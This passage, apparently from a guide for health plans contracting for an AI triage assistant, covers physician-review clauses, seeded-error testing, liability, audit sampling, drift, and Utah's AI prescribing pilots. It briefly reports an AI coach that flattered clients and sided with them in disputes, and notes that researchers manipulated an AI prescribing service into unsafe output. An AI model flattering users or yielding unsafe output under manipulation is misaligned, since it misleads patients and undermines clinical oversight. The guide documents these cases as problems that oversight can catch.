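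The change to uptime would have a large financial effect. Under the sample wording, an assistant that answers members all night with no physician supporting it is fully "up". If the contract counts that time as downtime, one such eight-hour night reduces a 30-day month's uptime to 98.9%. At the sample's rate of 5% for each 0.1 percentage point, the plan would receive a 50% credit.

The confidentiality clause covers performance benchmarks, so a vendor could argue that it bars a plan from telling another plan how badly its reviewers did in a test. The sample protects reports to regulators but not warnings to other buyers. The contract should exclude safety findings from confidential information, as long as they identify no patient.

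### A model clause

The clause below fits the hypothetical assistant. Counsel would need to adapt it to each state, and the numbers are starting points.

> 1. Vendor shall provide physician review for every function in Schedule A, as Schedule A specifies. Vendor shall not release an output marked "review before release" until a Reviewing Physician approves it.
> 2. A Reviewing Physician holds an active license in the state where the member is, currently practices a specialty listed in Schedule A, and can open the member's record and call the member. Vendor shall not pay Reviewing Physicians by the case or for agreeing with the AI.
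> 3. A Reviewing Physician shall decide each urgency case within 20 minutes of the member's last message. Until then, the AI shall display the safety advice in Schedule B. If 20 minutes pass without a decision, that advice stands, and a Reviewing Physician shall call the member within the next 30 minutes.
> 4. One Reviewing Physician may raise the urgency of an output, but two must agree to lower it.
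> 5. Plan may run seeded-error tests without notice, twice a year and after any change that affects triage. In each test, Reviewing Physicians shall catch at least 88 of 100 dangerous errors and shall downgrade no more than 2 of 100 emergencies that the AI recognized.
> 6. For each review, Vendor shall record the AI's draft, the released version, the physician's name, the reason for any change, when the physician opened and decided the case, and which records the physician opened. Vendor shall send this information to Plan monthly.
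> 7. If Reviewing Physicians fail a test, a second Reviewing Physician shall read every urgency case before release, at Vendor's expense, until they pass another test. After two failures in a row, Plan may end the agreement without penalty. Plan's medical director may suspend any function by written notice, and fees for that function stop the same day.

The AI's functions belong in a schedule because they will change more often than the rest of the contract. The schedule should describe what the AI does, since a product name such as "Care Guide" could cover new functions next year. It also holds the list of danger symptoms, so the vendor can't shorten that list without the plan's consent.

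The American Medical Association's *Minimum Payer Communication Quality Standards* (2025) reprints an existing AMA policy that a "qualified human" should be able to step in. The policy defines this person as a licensed physician who also has the training to provide the same service without AI. Requiring current practice in a suitable specialty is one way to apply that definition to triage.

The maximum wait largely determines how many physicians the vendor needs. In the earlier example of five eight-minute cases arriving together, one physician finishes two within 20 minutes and two physicians finish four. A vendor that accepts the limit has to schedule enough physicians for the busy hours. A vendor may prefer to promise an average wait, which it could meet even if some members wait an hour.

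Vendors will object, with some justification, that a pass mark of 88 is harsh when the aim is a true rate of at least 80%. A team that catches 85% of errors would fail about three tests in four, and even one that catches 92% would fail about one in 17. The first failure therefore leads to extra review and a new test, and the plan can leave the contract only after a second. A larger test would be fairer to the vendor and is an option if the vendor is willing to share the cost.

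Some vendors may refuse to promise any number. Epstein Becker Green's *Essential Checklist* says that most AI vendors disclaim warranties about the accuracy of their output, and it advises buyers to replace broad guarantees with specific metrics. A vendor can promise a catch rate more easily than accuracy, because the catch rate measures the work of people the vendor selects, trains and schedules.

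The list of records includes what the physician opened, because signatures and times alone can't show whether anyone looked at the member's history.

The remedy is extra review rather than a refund, because a refund wouldn't protect anyone. In the hypothetical plan, having a second physician read about 583 cases a month takes 78 hours and costs the vendor roughly $15,600. Two physicians who each catch 80% of errors would together catch 96% if their mistakes were unrelated. In practice they will catch fewer, because both tend to miss the same errors in difficult cases.

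A small plan may not get all of these terms. It should insist on the records and the right to suspend, which place little burden on an honest vendor and let the plan discover and stop a failure. An employer that gets the assistant through a large insurer can ask the insurer to show that its contract with the vendor contains these terms.

### Who may learn from the corrections

A plan wants to control its members' data and also wants the AI to improve when a physician corrects it, but the sample contract makes these goals conflict.

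Under the Health Sector Coordinating Council's wording, the customer owns all annotations and feedback, and the vendor may not use them to "train, retrain, fine-tune, validate, or improve" any AI model without written consent. The ban on validating is a particular problem because the same contract requires the vendor to revalidate the model after every update. If a physician corrects the AI's advice about worsening seizures, the vendor can't use that conversation without consent to check that its next version gets the case right, and would have to revalidate with other data.

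The sample also gives the customer ownership of any custom model trained on its data, and forbids mixing that data with other customers'. This is reasonable for a hospital that commissions its own model. But a vendor that serves five health plans probably runs one model for all of them, and each plan's members would be safer if that model were trained on corrections from all five.

The restrictions exist for good reasons. A correction usually includes part of a conversation about someone's health, and a vendor could use it to build unrelated products. The way out is to give different permissions for different uses:

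> Plan owns all Corrections. A Correction is a Reviewing Physician's change to an output, the reason for it, and the part of the conversation needed to understand it. Vendor may use Corrections to fix the AI's behavior for Plan's members and to test any version of the AI that serves them. Vendor may use Corrections to train or test models that serve other customers only after de-identifying them under HIPAA, only to make the functions in Schedule A safer, and only during the term of this agreement. Vendor shall exclude the Corrections of members who opt out. Vendor shall not sell Corrections or use them in products for claims, pricing or marketing. Plan may withdraw its permission for future training at any time.

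HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, allows data to be de-identified either by removing a fixed list of identifiers or by having an expert determine that the risk of identifying anyone is very small. The plan should ask for the expert's determination, because conversations are hard to de-identify. A member may mention a rare disease and her employer in the same sentence. De-identification has to happen before training, since a vendor can't easily remove one plan's corrections from a finished model. The opt-out follows AMA policy, under which people should be able to keep their data out of generative AI tools, including the data used to train them.

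The same permission has to go into the business associate agreement, the contract HIPAA requires when a vendor handles patient data for a plan. The council's sample agreement has its own ban on training, which would otherwise still apply. A plan that refuses any shared training can still allow fixes and tests for its own members, without which it would have no feedback loop.

### Who pays when a member comes to harm

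An injured member hasn't signed the vendor's contract and can sue the vendor, the reviewing physician, the plan or all three. Courts will decide who owes the member compensation, under laws that vary by state and by type of plan. The contract mainly settles who reimburses whom afterwards, and who must carry enough insurance to do so.

The American Medical Association (AMA) holds that liability should fall on whoever is best placed to know an AI system's risks and prevent harm. In its view, that is the developer for autonomous systems that screen, diagnose or treat, and the developer must accept liability for system failure or misdiagnosis and carry medical liability insurance. Anyone who mandates the use of an AI system in a way that prevents others from reducing the risk should bear the liability. It also holds that physicians shouldn't be liable if they had no reason to know of a problem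 with the tool. These positions are AMA policy, not law, and they come from an organization whose members would otherwise face many of the claims.

If a physician must approve the output, the vendor can argue that its system isn't "autonomous" and that the physician made the decision. The reviewer would then become the liability sink that critics of clinician oversight warn about. The contract should state that physician review doesn't reduce the vendor's responsibility for faults in the AI, in the review screen or in staffing.

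The table suggests a fair division for the hypothetical plan.

| What went wrong | Who should bear the cost |
|---|---|
| The AI never asked about a key symptom, and the transcript gave the physician no reason to suspect it | Vendor |
| The transcript showed the danger, and a physician with enough time approved the wrong advice | The physician's malpractice insurer, and the vendor if it employs the physician |
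| The physician had 40 seconds per case because the vendor understaffed the shift | Vendor |
| The plan had the vendor make the AI less cautious in order to reduce emergency visits | Plan |
| The plan made members use the assistant before they could see a doctor, and the delay caused the harm | Plan |

The council warns against capping damages inappropriately when AI harms a patient, but its sample contract makes no exception for such harm. It lifts the cap only for data breaches, intellectual property, gross negligence or willful misconduct, and privacy violations. Suppose the hypothetical plan pays $3 million a year, the cap equals one year's fees, and a court awards $8 million to a member left disabled by a missed stroke. If the vendor was careless but not grossly negligent, it could owe the plan at most $3 million. The sample also requires the vendor to indemnify the customer for claims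 over AI outputs, but the same cap may apply.

A plan should ask the vendor to exclude bodily injury from the liability cap. If the vendor refuses, a separate, higher cap that matches its insurance is a workable compromise. Epstein Becker Green also recommends caps that reflect clinical risk. The plan should read the vendor's insurance policy, because a policy that covers physician malpractice may not cover advice that no physician saw.

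### The person who can refuse

The council's guide includes a chart of who does what at each stage of a purchase. Security, technology, compliance and legal executives are accountable for most of the steps before launch. Clinical leaders are consulted on many steps but accountable for none, and they have no role in negotiating the contract. That may work for email software, but for a triage assistant it means that nobody with clinical authority has to approve the terms for physician review of the AI.

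Before vendor presentations begin, the plan's own policy should give its medical director the power to refuse adoption. The governing body that NCQA expects can still reject a product the medical director likes, but it shouldn't be able to overrule a refusal on safety grounds. The medical director's bonus can't depend on the launch date or on savings from fewer emergency visits. If the vendor's reviewers catch 79 of 100 errors and the sales team offers a discount to go live anyway, the medical director has to be able to refuse without anyone's approval.

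## Running the feedback loop after launch

The contract entitles the plan to a monthly file of the AI's drafts, the physicians' changes and their reasons, but the assistant won't improve until somebody acts on that file. Suppose a member writes that her back has hurt for a week, that she has gone numb around the groin and that she can hardly pass urine. These can be signs of pressure on the nerves at the base of the spine, which needs emergency treatment. The AI drafts advice to see her doctor this week. Numbness is on the danger list, so a physician reads the conversation and sends her to an emergency department. A complete feedback loop has six steps:

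1. Capture the signal. The software keeps the AI's draft, the physician's version and the reason for the change.
2. Judge it. A physician who doesn't work for the vendor decides whether the AI was wrong and how much harm the advice could have done. Some corrections are themselves mistakes.
3. Find the cause. Here, the vendor's instructions on back pain tell the AI to ask about injuries and leg pain but never mention the bladder.
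4. Change the system or the workflow. The same day, the vendor adds a rule that gives emergency advice to anyone who reports this combination of symptoms. It rewrites the instructions later. Staff also search past conversations for the same symptoms, because the AI has probably given other members the same answer.
5. Retest. Testers write 30 new conversations that describe the danger in different words, and 30 about ordinary back pain, to check that the new rule doesn't send everyone with a sore back to the hospital.
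6. Tell the reviewers what changed.

The last step is easy to forget. Reviewers who know that the AI handles a symptom badly learn to compensate, and they can keep compensating after the vendor fixes the problem. For example, if they have spent months lowering the urgency of false alarms about panic attacks, they may keep downgrading the alerts even when most of those that remain are real.

Each open case needs a deadline and one owner at the plan. For a dangerous error, reasonable deadlines are 24 hours for a temporary rule, a week for finding the cause and 30 days for a retest.

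### Where loops usually break

Many feedback loops fail at the first step, reporting. In *AI Safety in Health Systems*, a Duke University white paper, Joyce, Economou and Silcox (2026) write that patients and families are often the first to notice harm but rarely see the AI a hospital uses. Their reports may therefore not mention it. Clinicians may also fail to report an event or blame something else. Health plan members who use an AI assistant at least know they used it, but an emergency physician who treats one of them probably doesn't.

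Duke Health added an AI flag to the safety report that staff already use. When someone sets the flag, a clinical reviewer and a monitor from the AI governance team join the usual investigation. They work with two people accountable for that tool, one for its clinical use and one for the model. The clinical reviewer records the severity, root cause and fix, even if nobody was harmed. Economou works at Duke Health, and the white paper describes the design without showing how many more events it finds. Still, a plan could copy it cheaply by adding one question to its complaint form and its nurse line's script: did the assistant give you advice about this problem?

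The investigation can also stall because nobody has the authority to finish it. Joyce and colleagues find that often no one is clearly accountable for an individual tool. In the back pain case, the vendor's engineers might wait for a clinical decision while the plan's medical director assumes they have already made the change.

In *Medical Staff Oversight of Hospital Augmented Intelligence*, an April 2026 proposal to the American Medical Association, Gold asked for physicians to meet regularly, as often as weekly, to review the outcomes of all patients whose care involved AI recommendations. The hypothetical plan has more than 1,900 conversations a week, so its meeting would have to be limited to the serious corrections, the latest audit and every case past its deadline.

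### A sepsis model that hundreds of hospitals adopted

A feedback loop can also fail because nobody outside the vendor checks the product. In 2018, Epic Systems, a large supplier of electronic health records, released a model that warns hospitals about sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) then tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, 7% of which involved sepsis.

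*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* reports an area under the curve of 0.63. The area under the curve is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is chance. According to *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83 from three sites, but the combined result from outside tests was 0.65. At standard settings, the model detected only 33% of sepsis cases, and 12% of its alerts were correct, according to *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*.

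In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but defined sepsis by billing codes alone, which he considered imprecise. Epic's sepsis model also used antibiotic orders as a predictor. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so an alert that depends on the order adds little.

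Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which each hospital can tune to its own patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports that the new version had an area under the curve of 0.82 to 0.92 at four health systems and outperformed the original at all four. Yet in August 2025, four years after the outside test and three years after the replacement came out, more than 100 organizations were still using the original, so the fix had not reached their patients.

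The weakness was probably there from the start, so a plan that watches only for decline could miss this kind of fault. The results also varied by site. One health system had to set the alert at a score of 14 to catch 60% of sepsis cases, while another had to set it at 37. A vendor's results from another health plan are therefore useful background, but they can't replace the plan's own audit.

### What each signal can show

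Overrides are the easiest signal to collect but among the hardest to interpret, because a low override rate may mean either that the AI is good or that the reviewers aren't paying attention. The table shows two versions of the hypothetical plan's queue of 7,000 danger-symptom cases. It counts only the overrides that correct an undertriaged emergency.

| | Better AI, attentive reviewers | Unchanged AI, inattentive reviewers |
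|---|---|---|
| Undertriaged emergencies in the queue | 40 | 160 |
| Share that reviewers catch | 80% | 20% |
| Overrides | 32 | 32 |
| Override rate | 0.46% | 0.46% |
| Emergencies that get past the reviewers | 8 | 128 |
| Seeded errors caught, out of 100 | About 80 | About 20 |

The monthly override rate can fall because the AI has improved or because physicians are reviewing less carefully, and it can rise for the opposite reasons. The plan can distinguish these causes by seeding cases with known errors and measuring how many the physicians catch. It should therefore show the latest seeded-error result next to the override rate, and separate overrides that raise the urgency from those that lower it.

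Complaints reveal problems that no physician would see in a transcript, such as advice that a member misunderstood. But members can only complain about what they notice. Someone who spent six hours in an emergency department for a harmless rash knows the advice was poor, while someone who rested at home through a small heart attack may not. A plan that adjusts the AI in response to complaints will therefore tend to make it less cautious. A button that lets members mark an answer as strange is easy to add and may bring earlier warnings, but it has the same bias.

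Incident reports contain more detail, because a clinician has usually looked into what happened. They depend on someone recognizing the AI's part in the event and taking the time to write it down, so the number of reports is a poor measure of the number of errors. A sudden fall in reports may only mean that staff have stopped sending them. Near misses, where someone caught the error before it did harm, should be reported and investigated in the same way, because they are more common than injuries and can expose the same fault.

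A health plan can use claims to match each conversation that ended in non-emergency advice to any emergency visit or admission in the next three days. A hospital may never learn that a patient it reassured went to a different hospital, but the plan receives the bills from both.

Most of the matches will be coincidences. Suppose the hypothetical plan's 500,000 members make 150,000 emergency visits a year, so that about 0.25% of members make one in any three-day period. Roughly 97,000 conversations a year end in non-emergency advice, so about 240 would precede an emergency visit by chance alone. In the earlier example, 72 undertriaged emergencies a year get past both the symptom rule and the reviewers. If half of those members go to an emergency department within three days, the list contains 36 real errors among about 276 matches, or one in eight. The list is therefore a poor measure of the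 error rate, but it is a good way to choose conversations for a physician to review. People who ask about symptoms are sicker than average, so the real list would contain more coincidences.

Claims arrive weeks late, and they omit members who died at home, recovered by luck or left the plan. Diagnosis codes can also change even when patients' illnesses haven't. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* suggests that discharge codes are more vulnerable to changes in coding policy than diagnoses based on lab values. Before anyone blames the AI for a jump in missed cases, an analyst should check whether hospitals have started coding the condition differently. The matched list should go only to the clinical quality team, not to claims staff.

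### How many conversations to audit

An audit in which physicians read a sample of conversations can find errors without waiting for complaints or claims. But serious errors are rare, so a sample can miss them. If a share *p* of conversations contains a serious error, the chance that a random sample of *n* conversations contains none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

The hypothetical AI undertriages 200 emergencies per 100,000 conversations, so *p* is 0.002. A random audit of 1,000 conversations should find two of these errors on average, but 13.5% of the time it will find none, which would suggest that the AI makes no dangerous errors. Reading the conversations at four minutes each takes 67 hours and costs about $13,000.

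Even if a larger sample contains no errors, the true error rate may not be zero. The highest rate reasonably compatible with finding no errors in *n* conversations is about 3 divided by *n*. At that rate, a sample of that size would contain no errors only 5% of the time. Zero errors in 3,000 conversations is therefore evidence only that the rate is below about 0.1%, which for this plan could still mean 100 undertriaged emergencies a year.

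Random audits are also slow to reveal a change. If the AI's error rate doubled, the average number of errors in a sample of 1,000 would rise from two to four. But a single audit would find four or more errors 14% of the time even if the rate hadn't changed, and two or fewer 24% of the time even if it had doubled.

Sampling where errors are more likely helps a great deal. The table shows samples of 1,000 from different groups of conversations.

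| Sample drawn from | Conversations | Undertriaged emergencies | Expected in the sample | Chance of finding none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All conversations | 100,000 | 200 | 2 | 13.5% |
| Danger symptom reported, non-emergency advice drafted | 7,000 | 160 | 23 | Close to zero |
| No listed danger symptom | 90,000 | 40 | 0.4 | 64% |

At the current error rate, the sample from the danger-symptom group would usually contain between 14 and 32 errors. If the rate doubled, it would usually contain between 34 and 58, and the medical director would notice the difference. The auditors should judge the AI's original draft before they see how the reviewing physician handled it, so that they learn both how often the AI errs and how often the reviewer catches the errors.

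Auditors have to report which group they sampled. If they find 23 errors in 1,000 danger-symptom cases, the error rate is 2.3% for that group, and presenting it as the rate for the whole product would overstate the problem more than tenfold. To estimate total errors for the year, the analyst multiplies each group's error rate by its number of cases and adds the results.

The 90,000 conversations with no listed symptom remain hard to check. Suppose the plan reads 700 danger-symptom cases and 300 of the others. It finds 16 errors in the 700, which suggests about 160 in the whole danger-symptom group, and none in the 300. By the rule above, finding none in 300 is compatible with an error rate of 1%, or 900 errors a year, so it offers almost no reassurance. The random part of the audit is still worth doing, because a single error there may reveal a symptom missing from the danger list. But most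 of the effort outside the danger-symptom group should go to sources more likely to turn up errors, such as the claims matches and members who come back about the same problem within a day or two.

### A loop that covers 350,000 conversations

Grow Therapy, a US company that connects patients with more than 25,000 mental health clinicians, has published an account of its own feedback loop. *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (Scult, Havlik and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI coach that the company's clients use between therapy sessions, and covers 352,649 conversations over about ten months. Scult and colleagues reject clinician review of every output because, they argue, people struggle to watch for rare events for more than about 30 minutes. They use three layers of protection instead.

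The preventive layer comes before launch. The coach may help clients practice skills and reflect, but it may not diagnose, recommend medication or handle a crisis. Psychologists wrote its instructions and test cases. In one test, a simulated client asks for help with anxiety and gradually reveals that they have been taking extra doses of a prescribed drug.

In the real-time layer, one language model writes the coach's reply while a separate one checks the client's message for signs of danger, such as suicidal thoughts, violence at home or a medical emergency. If the concern is serious, the software pauses the chat, shows a crisis line and alerts the client's therapist, who decides whether the client may use the coach again.

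In the evaluation layer, a language model scores every finished conversation for safety, empathy and other qualities, and licensed psychologists and social workers read a subset. They prioritize safety events, read more of the low-scoring and unusually long conversations, and include a random sample of unflagged conversations.

The clinicians' review led to two changes. Reviewers saw that the safety system was unnecessarily sending clients with panic-like symptoms to crisis resources, so the company adjusted the thresholds. They also found that the coach took clients' side in disputes instead of helping them consider their own part. The company traced this to the coach's memory of the conversation, which led it to adopt more of the client's view with every turn, and shortened that memory. In retests, the safety system made fewer needless interruptions without missing more real crises, and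 the coach flattered clients less.

The memory fix is a good example of addressing a cause, since a new instruction to be less agreeable might have treated only the symptom. The panic fix would be riskier in a health plan's triage assistant because chest tightness and a racing heart can come from panic or from a heart attack. The retest would need many cases of both, and Scult and colleagues give no numbers for their own retest.

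Three of the five authors are Grow Therapy employees, one advises the company and one works with it on research. They don't report how many dangerous conversations all three layers missed, which is the number a buyer would most want to know.

Their main figure on the automated scoring is that clinicians confirmed poor quality about four times as often in flagged conversations as in unflagged ones. The share of poor conversations the software catches also depends on how many it flags. Suppose it flags 100 out of 1,000, and that 20% of those are poor, compared with 5% of the other 900. It would then catch 20 poor conversations and miss 45, more than two-thirds of the total. The scoring helps clinicians find problems with less reading, but they still need to read the random sample.

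The coach's users already have a therapist who can read the conversations and switch the coach off. Many health plan assistants have no one in that role, so a plan that copies the three layers has to provide someone.

### When the feedback misleads

A plan can collect every signal and still teach the AI the wrong lesson, because the AI influences the feedback.

An AI's influence on the corrections people make is easy to overlook. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, had 410 people label excerpts from community conversations by theme. Some worked alone, while others saw labels suggested by a language model. People readily adopted the suggestions, which made them more confident but not faster. When the researchers used the assisted labels as the answer key, the AI's measured performance rose significantly, although its answers hadn't changed.

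These were online workers who chose among debatable themes, and physicians who judge emergencies may shift less, though the automation bias experiments show that physicians also shift. In the example of inattentive reviewers, the AI makes 160 errors in the danger-symptom queue and reviewers correct 32. A vendor that counts every approved draft as correct would report only those 32 errors. If it then trained the next version on the approved drafts, it would present 128 wrong answers as correct.

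Scult and colleagues advise clinicians to look for growing agreement between automated and human evaluation as a sign that the feedback loop is working. This advice is sound only if clinicians give their ratings before seeing the software's. The hypothetical plan already hides the AI's rating in one of every 20 escalated cases. This produces 750 independent judgments a year, which are a much better standard for checking the AI than the approved drafts are.

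The AI also changes the outcomes that people later use to grade it. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) explain in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* that when a warning leads to successful treatment, the predicted harm never happens and the warning looks like a false alarm, so the system scores worse as it protects patients better. In their simulations, when a model raised the probability of treatment by 16 percentage points, its measured sensitivity differed from the true value by about 40%, although the model hadn't changed.

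Suppose the hypothetical plan's vendor counts an emergency as real only if the member is admitted to the hospital. The assistant sends 3,000 members to emergency care, of whom 1,800 have true emergencies. If prompt treatment keeps 600 of those 1,800 from being admitted, only 1,200 count, and the share of correct emergency advice appears to be 40% instead of 60%. The vendor may conclude that the AI is too cautious and raise the threshold for emergency advice, which would harm the members this advice had been helping.

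Distortion can also make a model look better than it is. The 2026 sepsis study counted a patient as having sepsis only after clinicians had ordered cultures and antibiotics. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that alerts may have prompted some of those orders and so inflated the measured accuracy, although sepsis rates at the four health systems stayed in line with earlier years. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* describes a worse possibility, in which a model remains accurate after launch while its use harms patients. If doctors withhold treatment from patients whom a model predicts will do badly, those patients do badly and the prediction appears correct.

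Ansari and colleagues show that outcomes among patients who received no warning remain a fair test of a model, provided that the model changes care only through its warnings. A member-facing assistant doesn't meet that condition, because telling members "you can wait until Monday" also changes what they do. The statistical correction that Ansari and colleagues propose for the other measures applies to a single yes-or-no prediction per patient, not to a long conversation. A simpler remedy for a health plan is to have physicians judge whether the advice was right before they learn what happened afterwards, based on what the member had reported and what the AI should have asked. The plan can use outcomes to find cases worth reviewing, but physicians shouldn't use them to judge the advice.

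Retraining can build either distortion into the next version. OR Manager's *Study evaluates the effectiveness of predictive AI in healthcare settings, identifies shortcomings* (2023) describes a simulation based on 130,000 critical care admissions. The researchers simulated retraining a model after hospitals had used it, building a new model where another had already influenced care, and running two models at once. They found that using a model can change the conditions it learned from and make it perform worse. In Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?*, researcher Akhil Vaid recommends that health systems track which patients AI predictions have affected.

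For a health plan, that means recording the AI's advice with each stored conversation, along with whether the physician saw it before judging the case, what advice the member received and, if known, what the member did. Without this information, nobody can later tell which records the AI has influenced, so the vendor can't leave them out or correct them.

### Drift and model updates

An AI system's performance can also change while its software stays the same. Members may start taking a new drug with side effects that were rare in its training data, or the plan may win a contract with an employer whose workers are much older. A single summary figure can miss this drift. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* tested a model that predicts which emergency patients will need a hospital bed. Its area under the curve, which measures how well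 it ranks patients, was 0.860 in the training data from 2016 and 2017 and averaged 0.875 over the next six years. But the error in its daily forecast of beds rose from 0.04 to an average of 7.42, which made the forecast much less useful for staffing a ward.

A triage assistant could fail in a similar way if it still ranked members correctly by urgency but gave all of them slightly less urgent advice. The plan should therefore track missed emergencies, both in total and by age, sex and language.

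Limits set in advance prevent arguments about whether a decline is serious. *Ensuring fair, safe, and interpretable artificial intelligence-based prediction tools* describes a cancer model that may stay in use only if its area under the curve remains within 0.10 of the original and each demographic group's result is within 20% of the others'. Both limits would be loose for triage. Under the first, Epic's model could have fallen from 0.76 to 0.66 and stayed in use. Under the second, the assistant could recognize 88% of women's emergencies and 92% of men's, although its miss rate would be 50% higher for women (12% against 8%). The plan should therefore set its limits on the percentage of emergencies missed.

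An update can change everything in one night. The Joint Commission and CHAI advise organizations to check tools more often the closer they are to decisions about care, and note that an update may require an unplanned check. The contract already gives the plan notice and the right to delay an update. It can use that time as follows:

1. Get a written list of what changed, including instructions, thresholds and data sources as well as the model.
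2. Run a fixed set of 300 conversations through both versions: 100 past errors, 100 emergencies that the AI recognized and 100 harmless complaints. Repeat each several times, because the same model can give different answers to the same question.
3. Run the new version silently for two weeks. It drafts advice in real conversations, but members see only the old version's answers.
4. Have physicians read every conversation in which the two versions disagree about urgency.
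5. After release, retest the reviewers and double the audit for a month.

The silent run takes little physician time. The plan has about 3,850 conversations in two weeks, and if the versions disagree in 2% of them, physicians have 77 to read, which takes about ten hours at eight minutes each. The silent run can't show how members would respond to the new version's questions, because their replies are to the old version's. Testers therefore also need to hold some complete conversations with the new version.

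Running both versions on the fixed set makes the comparison fair to the new one. The 100 recognized emergencies are in the set because the old version once got them right, and it might miss a few on a second attempt. The plan's physicians should also write new variants of the past errors each time, because a vendor that has seen the originals can fix those exact conversations without fixing the underlying fault.

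### Reporting events outside the plan

Other health plans may be using the same assistant, and their members face the same fault until those plans learn of it. The Joint Commission and CHAI recommend voluntary, confidential reports to an independent organization that can share the lessons. The reports should be blinded, so that readers can't identify the organization that sent them. They should cover unsafe recommendations, biased outputs and major declines in performance after an update, including near misses as well as events that caused harm. The guidance suggests using existing channels where possible, such as the Joint Commission's process for serious events or a patient safety organization, a federally listed body that collects and analyzes such reports. If the AI is a regulated device, the FDA's reporting channels also apply.

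A health plan's safety analyses may not have the same legal protection as a hospital's. *Title 42* of the U.S. Code generally prevents courts from ordering the disclosure of analyses that a "provider" prepares for a patient safety organization and sends to it. The law defines a provider as a person or organization licensed or otherwise authorized under state law to provide health care services. Its examples include hospitals, physicians and pharmacies but not insurers or employers, though regulations can add others. An insurer also can't run its own patient safety organization. A court may therefore be able to order a plan to hand over a frank analysis of a missed emergency, even if the plan sent it to a patient safety organization.

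The medical group that employs the reviewing physicians is more likely to qualify as a provider. It could prepare and submit the analysis if counsel agrees and the contract requires it. Even then, the protection doesn't cover the conversation, the medical record or anything else that exists separately from the report, so an injured member can still obtain evidence of what the assistant wrote.

A useful report can be short. For the member with back pain, it would name the product and version, describe the symptoms and the advice the AI drafted, and state that a physician caught the error before she saw it. It would also include the missing bladder question, the new rule and the result of the retest. It would leave out her name, her employer and the plan's name. Another plan's medical director could type the same symptoms into their own assistant that afternoon.

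## Deciding when to relax, tighten or stop

The plan's audits and tests will sometimes show that physicians are reading cases they no longer need to, or skipping cases they should see. If the contract fixes one level of review for its whole term, the plan can't act on either finding. The contract needs written triggers for relaxing and tightening review, and both sides should agree on them before launch, when neither has results to defend.

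The American Medical Association's October 2026 framework supports this approach, since under it AI gains clinical authority only through evidence. The framework also offers four questions to guide decisions on liability and licensure, as Bruce (2026) reports in Becker's Hospital Review. A buyer still has to decide how much evidence is enough, which Utah has tried to quantify.

### Utah's AI prescription renewals

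Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can exempt a company from a state rule for up to 12 months so that the company can test a product. Doctronic, which runs a health chatbot and sells video visits with doctors, received an exemption that lets its AI renew prescriptions. The exemption covers about 190 drugs for chronic conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. It excludes controlled substances, injectables and drugs that need routine lab tests. The AI can renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it can't start a drug or change a dose.

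A patient proves their identity and photographs the label on the old prescription. The software checks a national pharmacy database, and the AI asks about side effects, other medicines and recent illness. If it finds no problem, it approves the renewal. Otherwise a physician takes over (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets three phases:

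1. For the first 250 patients, a physician reviews each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
2. For the next 1,000 patients, a physician reviews each renewal afterwards.
3. From then on, physicians review 5–10% of renewals each month.

The agreement lists measures for each phase, such as how often physicians agree with the AI, but sets no pass mark for any of them. The first phase also provided little evidence about each drug, because 250 patients spread over 190 drugs is little more than one patient per drug. The state has since corrected this by having each group of drugs advance separately, after 250 prescriptions in that group and with the approval of the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, according to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

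The state also tightened the rules for individual drugs. It removed flecainide, which treats abnormal heart rhythms, and butalbital. In May, the office's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) proposed that the AI ask about signs of bleeding before each renewal of certain blood thinners and refer any "yes" to a physician. Patients on those drugs would also see a physician at about day 90. A health plan can likewise restrict the riskiest part of a function without returning all of it to full review.

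### What Utah's results show

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports the first five months of results. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. For the rest, the physician asked for more information and a second physician reviewed the case. One or the other approved the renewal in 97% of cases. The AI referred the remaining 28% of requests to physicians, who considered 31% of those referrals too cautious.

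The 97% agreement rate is the weaker figure. A second physician reviewed only the cases the first had not approved, which could raise the rate but never lower it. The physicians also worked for Doctronic, and because they judged each case on the information the AI had gathered, they could easily miss a problem it hadn't asked about. The state has begun an independent review.

About three months after launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy had received no reports of serious safety incidents but had no robust evidence of benefit either, according to its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. A physician had authorized every prescription, so the lack of such reports can't show how the AI would perform alone. Researchers have also manipulated an AI prescribing service into producing unsafe output, according to Zikry's Los Angeles Times op-ed.

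Fortune (2026) described the launch as AI prescribing with "no doctor required", but seven months later the pilot was still in its first phase. In April, Utah's medical licensing board had asked for the pilot to be suspended immediately. The Utah Department of Commerce pointed out in its *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) that a physician was still reviewing every refill. The pilot's first term ended in October 2026. The office may grant up to two 12-month extensions, each requiring a new decision, but its FAQ doesn't list an extension for Doctronic.

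### Choosing a pass mark

Utah's later agreements include numbers. Legion Health's AI renews prescriptions for psychiatric drugs such as antidepressants, and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy summarizes the terms in a fact sheet. Nolla Health's AI writes new prescriptions for acne creams and gels. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) explains Nolla's pass marks, and HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) gives the number of patients in each stage.

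| Pilot | Physician reviews every case before release | Physician reviews every case afterwards | To advance |
|---|---|---|---|
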